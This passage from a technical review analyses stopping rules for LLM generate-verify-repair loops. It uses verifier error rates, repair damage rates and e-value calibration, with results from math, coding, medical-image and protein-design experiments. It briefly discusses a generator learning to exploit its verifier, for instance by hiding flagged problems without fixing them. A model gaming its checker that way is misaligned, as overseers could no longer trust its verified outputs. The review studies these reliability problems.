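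Another odd result is that the rule did better with estimated rates than with true ones. The number of votes needed to stop suggests why. With the true rates, *b*\* is 0.289, so the loop returns an answer with five acceptances out of eight (*b* = 0.75) and repairs one with four (*b* = 0.27). In the first round this is the same as majority stopping, which explains why the two rules have nearly the same accuracy.

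The estimated *f* was 0.19 too low. If the other estimates were about right, an answer with four acceptances would have *b* = 0.71, and the loop would return it. The underestimate therefore probably offset another error in the model by keeping some correct answers away from a repairer that ruined most of the answers it worked on.

### Eight votes are not eight pieces of evidence

The other error is probably the assumption that the eight verdicts on an answer are independent. Four of the eight verdicts accepted the correct answer, 75 dollars. With the true average rates, the rule gives this answer a 27% chance of being correct and sends it to the sabotaged repairer. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, whether the answer is correct or wrong, four acceptances out of eight are much weaker evidence. The probability is then 55%, and the loop returns the correct answer.

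Results for Mistral-7B, also with a prompt mismatch, give better evidence that independence fails. Its verifier had *s* = 0.889 and *f* = 0.707, and its repairer fixed almost nothing (*r* = 0.014, *d* = 0.862). The formula sends an answer to repair only if it gets three or fewer acceptances out of eight. If verdicts were independent, a correct answer would get so few less than once in 1,000 times, so repair should have damaged none of the roughly 152 correct answers. Yet the rule with true rates lowered accuracy from 0.507 to 0.467, a net loss of 12 answers out of 300. Even if some cut-offs had been four acceptances, only about one correct answer would have gone to repair under independence.

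This problem persists with a better verifier. In another GSM8K test, Wu and colleagues used a process reward model, a model trained to score the steps of a solution, with *J* = 0.805. Five forced repairs lowered accuracy from 0.727 to 0.097. The rule with true rates ended at 0.663, 6.4 points worse than no repair. When a deterministic verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, it repeats the same mistake each time it checks that answer. The loop counts eight such repeats as independent rejections, so it assigns a probability close to 1 that the answer is wrong.

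An engineer can reduce this error by replacing the formula with the share of correct answers at each vote count in her labelled sample. If 60% of past answers with four acceptances out of eight were correct, she can set *b* = 0.6 for the next answer with that count. This requires enough labelled answers at each vote count, but no assumption about independence.

### A repairer that helps

Wu and colleagues also ran the loop on 200 problems without the mismatch. Repair then fixed 42% of wrong answers and made only 2% of correct ones wrong, so *b*\* was 0.954. Five forced repairs raised accuracy from 0.740 to 0.875, while VRR-Stop reached 0.845, a difference of only six problems. When repair does so little damage, stopping mainly misses chances to fix wrong answers that the verifier has accepted. This setting therefore gives no reason to prefer the rule over a fixed number of repairs, except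 to save compute.

The full set of results puts both GSM8K experiments in context. The last column is for a fallback that Wu and colleagues designed for cases in which the estimated rates are unreliable:

| Setting | *b*\* | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no mismatch | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatch | 0.289 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
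| Qwen2.5-7B, mismatch | 0 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B, mismatch | 0.015 | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3-8B, mismatch | 0.051 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| MATH-500 | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL, single tool calls | 0.192 | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

VRR-Stop beat no repair in two of the seven settings, tied with it in two and did worse in three. Much of its value in these tests comes from identifying harmful repairers. In the Qwen2.5-7B setting, for example, *r* was zero, so the rule never repaired anything. An engineer could identify a harmful repairer without any votes, using the labelled repairs she already needs to estimate *r* and *d*.

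### When the verifier can't tell right from wrong

The rule failed with Llama-3-8B, the verifier whose *J* was only 0.03. Repair ruined 94% of correct answers, so *b*\* was 0.051 and the loop should almost never have repaired. When the rule used the true rates, the loop never repaired and accuracy stayed at 0.803, but with the estimated rates accuracy fell to 0.223.

The cause was the false-rejection rate, which was estimated at 0.077 but was actually 0.609. This verifier accepts a correct answer about three times out of eight on average. With the true rates, three acceptances leave *b* at 0.80, because the votes carry almost no information. With the estimated rates, a correct answer should almost never get five rejections, so *b* drops to 0.002 and the answer goes to repair. If the votes were independent, about 84% of correct answers would get four or fewer acceptances, and the rule would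 send them all to a repairer that ruins nearly every answer it gets. By Wu and colleagues' own formula, the bad estimate lowered *b*, although they write that it raised *b*.

A low *J* doesn't always cause such a collapse. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly, the verifier had *J* = 0.07, but the rule still did about as well with estimated rates as with true ones. An estimation error lowers accuracy only if it moves *b* across the threshold. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, estimation errors reversed the decision 18.3% of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the gain or loss from repair was at most 0.10. When either was large, the errors reversed it 1.4% of the time.

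The fallback, VRR-Guard, uses none of the four rates. It keeps the best output so far, starting with the original, and replaces it only if a repaired version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. In the 75-dollar case it keeps the correct answer because a lead of six votes to four is too small. For Llama-3-8B it restored accuracy to 0.793. Most of that recovery came from requiring the five-vote margin, since choosing the output with the most votes would have scored 45 points lower.

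No output can get more than eight votes, so an output with four or more can never lose its place. A loop that uses the fallback can therefore stop as soon as an output reaches four votes. But with a verifier as harsh as Llama-3-8B, many outputs would go through all five repairs and 48 verdicts and still end up a point worse than with no repair. When *J* is close to zero and repair is known to be harmful, it is simpler not to repair.

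The fallback is more useful when the engineer doesn't know whether repair will help. It gained 7 points over no repair in the setting without a mismatch and lost at most 2 points in the others. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the five-vote margin by comparing results on the same seven settings. They also decided in advance which settings would use the fallback, so they did not test a loop that switches to it automatically.

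### Fixed budgets and vote counts

Most loops in practice use simpler rules. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a loop that runs at most three rounds and stops earlier if its error score stops improving. If the score gets clearly worse after a repair, the loop reverts to the previous version. Like VRR-Guard, this limits the damage from a bad repair, but only if the error score reflects that damage.

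No fixed number of repair rounds suits every repairer. For Qwen2.5-3B, five rounds gave the best result when the repairer was given the right problem and the worst when it wasn't. Letting the model decide when to stop isn't obviously better. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models improve their own answers, most models stopped after three or four turns on average, although much remained to be fixed.

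Majority stopping depends on the verdicts but not on *r* or *d*, so it always requires five acceptances out of eight. With the true rates and independent votes, VRR-Stop also requires five when Qwen2.5-3B has a mismatch, but seven when it doesn't, because another attempt is more attractive when the repairer is safe. The 85% acceptance rule always requires seven. This strictness hurts its accuracy under the mismatch, which is 0.562, because more correct answers fail the standard and go to a repairer that may damage them.

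The same issue arises for very capable systems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) presents a loop for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop returns a solution after it passes five consecutive checks and sends it to repair whenever it fails one. The loop gives up after ten consecutive failures and runs for at most 30 iterations.

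Requiring five passes in a row protects against false acceptance. But if the verifier passes a correct solution with probability *s* = 0.9 and its verdicts are independent, only 59% of correct solutions pass all five checks, and the other 41% go to repair at least once. That is acceptable if the repairer leaves correct solutions intact. If it ruins half of the correct solutions it receives, about a fifth of all correct solutions are lost at their first repair.

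### Looking more than one repair ahead

VRR-Stop compares stopping now with stopping after exactly one more repair, so it can stop too soon. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.7, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, if the verifier accepts the output three times out of four, then *b* = 0.900, just above the threshold of 0.889. The rule stops there because one repair would lower *b* to 0.895.

But the loop could judge the repaired output four more times and repair it again if at most two verdicts accept it. This would repair 92% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the correct ones. Two rounds would raise accuracy to 93.1%, so the first repair is worthwhile even though it alone would lower accuracy by half a point. This calculation assumes constant rates and independent verdicts. When those assumptions fail, a rule that stops early may do better than one that plans further ahead.

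Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, solve the planning problem in full for an easier kind of loop. A model rewrites a program to make it faster and use less memory. Running the program on tests gives a score from 0 to 1, and the loop keeps the best version so far. The value of being at score *x* in round *k* is:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{ payoff of *x*, −cost + expected *V*ₖ₊₁ after one more repair }

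The loop stops when the payoff from stopping is at least the value of continuing. Hammar and colleagues use this condition to show that if the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises, the best policy uses the same score threshold in every round. They then search for the best threshold by simulating the loop.

They used 50 programming tasks to learn how scores change and tested the threshold on 50 others, using Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. The threshold gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed budget from one to six rounds, for all three models and at all four values they placed on quality. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

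Their proof also implies that looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop this kind of loop. The retained score never falls, so once another repair isn't worth making, no later repair will be either. This guarantee doesn't hold for a loop that can't measure the true quality of its outputs, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one undetected. An engineer with a reliable test suite can therefore use a much simpler stopping rule than one who depends on a language model's verdicts.

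### Repair rates that change

VRR-Stop estimates *r* and *d* from the first round and uses them in every later round. Without the mismatch, Qwen2.5-3B's repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, probably because the easy errors had already been repaired. Constant rates would predict an accuracy of about 94% after five forced repairs, but Wu and colleagues observed 87.5%. If *d* was still 0.02 in the fifth round, the correct threshold was about 0.62 instead of 0.954.

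*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that accuracy on open-ended answers mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds, and that the model increasingly changed correct answers to wrong ones. The verifier may change too. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that text from earlier audits and repairs made some verifiers raise fewer false alarms.

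The repairer's input also affects *d*. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by a Mistral model, so *d* rose from 0.078 to 0.280. With *r* = 0.4, that would lower the stopping threshold from 0.84 to 0.59. An engineer who adds context to a repair prompt hoping to raise *r* therefore also needs to remeasure *d*.

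Even in the first round, the measured rates may not apply to the outputs that get repaired. Wu and colleagues estimated the rates by repairing every output, but the deployed rule repairs only those with few acceptances. Among these, the wrong outputs may have obvious errors that are easy to fix, and the correct ones may be unusual and easy to ruin. An engineer can check this by estimating *r* and *d* separately for outputs with few and with many acceptances.

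### Stronger generators leave less to repair

Wu and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the measured accuracies and repair rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The formulas still apply, and repair becomes harder to justify as the generator improves. Reitich notes that repairing every output raises accuracy only if *r* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *d*. At a base accuracy of 75%, *r* must be more than three times *d*, and at 95%, more than 19 times.

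He illustrates this with published results for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. GPT-4 answered 191 correctly at first, but only 183 after a round of self-correction. Only nine of the original answers were wrong, so even fixing all of them could not have made up for making more than nine of the 191 correct ones wrong.

Repairing only the outputs that the verifier rejects is safer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an identity for this kind of loop, which in the present notation is:

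change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*r* − *p*(1 − *s*)*d*

As *p* approaches 1, the first term goes to zero and only the damage remains. The same work found small net losses for frontier models on physical constants, which the models already knew well.

The false-acceptance rate *f* matters because the loop can fix only the errors that the verifier rejects. With *p* = 0.98 and *s*, *r* and *d* as in the earlier example, repairing rejected outputs raises accuracy by 0.07 points if *f* = 0.3 but lowers it by 0.25 points if *f* = 0.7. The higher value may well be the realistic one, since Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept more of the errors that strong generators make.

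VRR-Stop handles this case sensibly. After a single rejection, *b* is 0.875 if *f* = 0.3, so the loop repairs the output. If *f* = 0.7, *b* is 0.942, so the loop should return the output despite the rejection.

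## What if the error rate changes while the loop runs?

VRR-Stop uses the same four rates in every round. But even if the false-acceptance rate is constant, a loop's answers can become less trustworthy the longer it runs, because the problems still in the loop are increasingly the ones the generator can't solve.

### Retrying with a constant error rate

Suppose a generator gets 90% of its attempts right on half of its problems and never solves the other half. On both kinds of problem, the verifier accepts every correct answer (*s* = 1) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). The loop makes a fresh attempt after each rejection and returns nothing if it reaches its limit. For 1,000 problems:

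| Attempts allowed | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 110 | 80.4% |
| 2 | 486 | 191 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 489 | 255 | 65.7% |
| 5 | 489 | 347 | 58.5% |
| 10 | 489 | 457 | 51.7% |

Only 40 of the 440 problems left for the second attempt are easy, so the base accuracy *p* drops from 45% to 8%. The second attempt adds 36 correct answers and 81 wrong ones. On the third attempt, *p* is below 1%.

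The earlier result that a retry loop's accuracy settles at the precision therefore holds for each problem separately. Here the accuracy settles at 97.8% on the easy problems and 0% on the hard ones, for an average of 48.9% if the loop has no retry limit.

The size of the drop also depends on how false acceptances are spread across problems. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers on half of the hard problems and none on the other half. Precision on the first attempt is unchanged, but precision after ten attempts is 65.3% instead of 51.7%, because the loop never returns an answer to the problems on which the verifier rejects every wrong answer. An engineer who measures only the average *f* on first attempts can't tell these two verifiers apart.

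The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. In the table's example, a second attempt is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 45% of the benefit. If the harm is more than about 4.1 times the benefit, the engineer shouldn't use the loop at all.

### Resampling real programs

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. They collected at least 200 solutions per model to each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The verifier was HumanEval's own unit tests, and the oracle was HumanEval+, a much larger test suite. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed HumanEval's tests because they contained only integers.

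They then scored every limit up to 200 attempts, giving one point for a correct program and deducting between zero and eight points for a wrong one. With a deduction of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though there was no deduction for making more attempts. When the deduction for a wrong program was large enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

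Task difficulty explains this, much as it does in the example. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones left the loop within a few attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also describe this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. With *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.25, precision is 83.5% for answers accepted on the first attempt, 58.0% on the second and 41.8% on the third.

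Stroebl and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean 1 − precision, so neither its rise over repeated attempts nor its higher value for weaker models is evidence that *f* rises. Whether or not *f* rises, retrying can't raise a weak model's accuracy above its ceiling, so the weak model can't match a strong model whose accuracy on one attempt is already above that ceiling.

Precision fell steeply over successive attempts for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. An engineer would therefore do better to measure precision separately for each attempt number than to reuse a limit on attempts that was set for another model.

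### When the generator responds to the verdicts

Repair can also change *f*, because rewritten answers contain a different mix of errors from first drafts. For example, a generator may remove what the verifier flagged without fixing the underlying mistake.

Take the earlier generator with 300 plain slips and 100 subtle mistakes, which the verifier accepts 10% and 90% of the time. In the first round *f* is 0.3, and the verifier rejects 270 slips and 10 subtle mistakes. Suppose repair fixes 40% of each. Here are two possibilities for the 168 answers that are still wrong:

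| What repair does to errors it fails to fix | Plain slips | Subtle mistakes | *f* in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them as they were | 162 | 6 | 12.9% |
| Turns half of the slips into subtle mistakes | 81 | 87 | 51.4% |

In the first row, *f* falls because the verifier has already accepted most of the subtle mistakes, which removes them from the loop. In the second, adaptation outweighs this effect and *f* rises. So *f* won't necessarily rise in a repair loop, even if the generator learns something about the verifier's weaknesses.

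Wu and colleagues give a formula that helps to detect a change. If *Q* is the share of current outputs that are correct, the verifier accepts a share *f* + *JQ* of all outputs. When the error rates are constant and *J* is positive, acceptance falls whenever accuracy falls. So if acceptance rises while accuracy falls, by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one of the error rates has changed.

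For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3), and accuracy falls from 70% to 60% over several repairs. If *s* and *f* stay fixed, acceptance should fall from 72% to 66%. If it rises to 78% and *s* is still 0.9, then *f* has doubled to 0.6. An engineer needs labels from the later round to make this calculation, because she can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the answers or the verifier's errors have changed.

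### Five turns with a lenient verifier

Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop on medical images in which a lenient verifier gave feedback. They used the same six models that accepted their own errors too readily, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. They did 6,000 runs in all, 200 for each combination of model and dataset.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5–5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop must have spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. These figures imply that it spoiled roughly 8–15% of the initially correct answers.

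This is strong evidence that the loop didn't work, but not that *f* rose. By the fifth turn, the verifier had wrongly accepted an answer at least once in 87.7% of the runs that began wrong. That share was 9–15 percentage points lower at the first turn, or roughly 75%. If *f* had stayed at 75% and every verdict had been independent, nearly all of the remaining quarter would also have had a false acceptance by turn five, but only about half did. Corrections and runs that stopped early may explain part of the gap, but more likely the verifier tended to repeat its verdicts.

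To find out whether *f* changed, Jin and colleagues would need to take the wrong answers from each turn and have the same verifier judge them all in a fresh context. A higher acceptance rate for later answers would show that the feedback had made the errors more convincing.

Replacing the verifier helped much more than repeating the check. With MirageCheck, the procedure that uses a specific question about the image, the share of initially wrong runs with a false acceptance fell to 42.7%. Accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so better verification kept the loop from making answers worse but hardly improved them. MirageCheck took about nine model calls per answer in the settings where Jin and colleagues counted them.

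### A stopping rule with no fixed error rate

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) assumes no value for *f*. Its rule works even if the generator learns to exploit the verifier, provided it did so in the same way in past runs. The engineer collects complete past runs, with a verifier score and an oracle label for the proposal in every round. She uses some of these runs to measure evidence and the rest to decide how much evidence to require.

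The measure of evidence is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average over wrong proposals is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence that a proposal is correct. For example, take a verifier with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and give each acceptance the value *s*/*f* = 3 and each rejection the value (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) = 1/7. VRR-Stop uses the same factors to update the odds of correctness. Over wrong proposals, these values average 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. If *f* is really 0.7, however, they average about 2.1 and are no longer valid e-values.

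Hegazy and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each new proposal with wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. Let *L* be an estimate of how many times more often correct proposals get scores like this one than wrong proposals do. If the log contains *n* wrong proposals from that round, the e-value is:

*E* = (*n* + 1) × *L*(new) / (*L*(new) + sum of *L* over the *n* logged wrong proposals)

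If the new proposal is also wrong, it is one of *n* + 1 similar proposals, so its expected share of the total is 1/(*n* + 1) and *E* averages 1. A poor estimate of *L* makes it harder to recognise correct proposals but doesn't raise this average. With 199 logged wrong proposals whose *L* averages 1, a new proposal with *L* = 20 gets *E* = 18.3.

### Spreading the error budget over rounds

A wrong proposal's e-value is at most 1 on average, so it is rarely large. The chance that it reaches 300, for instance, is at most 1/300. This makes it possible to divide a total error budget, *α*, among the rounds.

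Suppose *α* is 10% and the loop has 30 rounds with equal shares. Each round is allowed a 1/300 chance of a false acceptance, so the loop accepts a proposal only if *E* is at least 300. These chances add up to at most 10%, however strongly the rounds depend on one another. If the loop is meant to return several proposals, the threshold is lower for proposals that qualify together. For example, two can qualify if each has an e-value of at least 150.

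These requirements can be too strict to be useful. With 199 logged wrong proposals, *E* is always below 200, so no proposal could qualify alone. Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply the budget by a factor *λ*, which they choose using the second set of labelled runs. They replay those runs with different values of *λ* and record the errors each value would have caused.

Choosing *λ* is hard because a larger budget doesn't always cause more errors. With a more permissive rule, the loop may stop at a correct proposal before a convincing wrong one appears. Standard methods for this kind of calibration assume that a larger budget never reduces errors. Hegazy and colleagues instead use the largest *λ* that their selection procedure would approve regardless of the errors in the new run. If no value qualifies, the loop accepts nothing.

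Allowing for the new run's unknown errors reduces the number of false acceptances permitted in calibration. With 100 calibration runs and *α* = 10%, at most nine can end in a false acceptance at the chosen *λ*, assuming each run returns one proposal. At *α* = 5%, at most four can. An engineer with fewer than 19 calibration runs can't support a 5% limit.

### What the guarantee covers

For a loop that returns one proposal, the guarantee is that a new run ends in a false acceptance with probability at most *α*. For a loop that returns several, the guarantee is that the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of returned proposals that are wrong, is at most *α*. A run that returns nothing counts as having a share of zero. The guarantee also holds if the engineer stops the run before it reaches its target number of proposals.

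The guarantee limits the share of all runs that return a wrong answer, which is different from guaranteeing the precision of the returned answers. If *α* is 10% and the loop returns an answer in only 20% of runs, up to half of the returned answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. If the loop returns an answer in 80% of runs, at most 12.5% of the returned answers are wrong. An engineer therefore also needs to know how often the loop returns an answer.

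The probability is also an average over problems and over possible sets of labelled runs. A loop could end in a false acceptance 2% of the time on easy problems and 18% on hard ones and still meet a 10% limit if the two are equally common. If users care most about the hard problems, the engineer should calibrate on those separately.

Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation designed to make a fixed *f* fail. Over 50 rounds, the verifier gradually moved its bonus from the correct target to a neighbouring wrong one, and the generator followed the high scores. With a 10% limit, the error at stopping averaged 8.2% over 20 repetitions. The rule therefore worked well even though the verifier became misleading during the run, but each simulated verifier drifted on the same schedule as those in the labelled runs.

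### Designing proteins against a cheap verifier

In their more realistic test, Hegazy and colleagues had two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, design protein structures around a fixed fragment, called a motif. A design is useful only if some amino acid sequence would fold into that structure. In each of 30 rounds, the generator proposed eight structures. After the first round, half of them were based on the previous round's winner. Another model suggested eight sequences for each structure, and the researchers used ESMFold, a fast structure predictor, to predict how all 64 would fold and find which came closest to the intended design.

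The oracle was AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor. It labelled the winning design in each round, so 300 runs per generator required 9,000 labels. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3's prediction matched the motif to within 0.75 ångströms and the surrounding structure to within 1.5, and met two confidence thresholds.

Hegazy and colleagues applied the rule to each run in turn without using its labels. They used 199 of the other 299 runs from the same generator as evidence and the remaining 100 to calibrate the budget. They set limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and aimed to return one, five or ten designs. As the limit became looser, the measured error rose and the rule returned more designs. The error changed little with the number of designs requested. They plot these error rates but don't print the values, so the 8.2% from the simulation is their clearest numerical check of the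 rule.

New runs in the protein test are also unusually likely to resemble the logged ones. The test's 300 targets come from only ten design tasks, each with 30 combinations of lengths for the parts on either side of the motif, so every test run shared its task with 29 others. This is a reasonable way to check whether the method works when its conditions hold, but it can't show whether the method would work on an unfamiliar motif. The guarantee covers only agreement with AlphaFold 3, which may be wrong about how a protein folds in a laboratory.

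### When new runs differ from the logged ones

The guarantee requires the labelled runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Independent runs of the same loop on problems from the same source satisfy this condition. The error rate can change from round to round, as long as it changes in the same way in the logs and in use.

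Replacing the generator can break this condition badly. Suppose a one-round loop returns whatever the verifier accepts, the generator is 60% accurate, and the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of *f* = 0.3. Then 12% of runs end in a false acceptance. If the engineer switches to an equally accurate generator whose mistakes are subtler, so that *f* = 0.7, 28% of runs do. The 12% limit that was correct for the old generator is now wrong, and she couldn't detect this from the old logs.

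A new verifier can cause the same problem by giving different scores to the same outputs. Each calibration therefore applies to a particular generator-verifier pair, repair prompt and mix of problems. Hegazy and colleagues accordingly calibrate RFdiffusion and Proteina separately. Since both generators worked on the same 300 targets, calibrating the rule on one and testing it on the other would be informative and require no new labels.

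Some changes do less harm if the engineer leaves the budget at its original size (*λ* = 1). Suppose a new generator makes twice as many errors, but the scores of its wrong proposals have the same distribution as before. The e-values of wrong proposals still average at most 1, so the original limit holds. Calibrating the budget to a larger size makes the rule useful but also more dependent on familiar conditions, because this argument then guarantees only a limit of *λ* × *α*. The protein test considered values of *λ* up to 20, at which a 10% limit would give no protection after such a change.

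An engineer can check for a change without rebuilding the whole log by taking a random sample of 100 new runs and labeling only the answers they return. This would usually detect a rise in false acceptances from 12% to 28%, but not one from 12% to 14%. Hegazy and colleagues suggest that weighting the old runs might extend the guarantee to changed conditions, but they haven't yet worked out how to combine these weights with their calibration method.

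### How many labels each rule needs

A rule based on estimated constants can use much less labelled data:

| | VRR-Stop | Rule by Hegazy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data in the main experiments | At most 300 pairs of outputs, before and after repair | 300 runs of 30 rounds per generator, or 9,000 outputs |
| Other data | Repeated verdicts without labels | Verifier scores from every round |
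| Main assumptions | Constant rates and independent verdicts | New runs exchangeable with logged runs |
| What it provides | An estimate of whether another repair will help | A limit on false acceptances |

The comparison makes VRR-Stop look slightly better than it is, because the unlabelled verdicts gave poor estimates of *f*. The labelled pairs are enough to estimate the repair threshold *b*\*, but don't guarantee any level of precision.

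The 9,000 labels also reflect a loop with 30 rounds. For a loop with one original answer and up to five repairs, 300 runs would need 1,800 labels. If production runs stopped at the first acceptance, the engineer can't tell from their logs what a stricter rule would have returned later, so she has to let the logged runs continue past that point.

The method needs many more runs when the generator is accurate. With six rounds, equal shares of a 10% budget and *λ* = 1, a proposal needs an e-value of at least 60 to qualify alone. This requires the log to contain at least 60 wrong proposals from the same round. If 5% of proposals are wrong, collecting them takes about 1,200 runs, or 7,200 labels, before any calibration. A larger *λ* reduces this number, but then the limit depends more heavily on new runs resembling old ones. The method is most practical when the oracle is an automatic test that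 is too slow to run inside the loop. It is much less practical when an expert must label each answer by hand.
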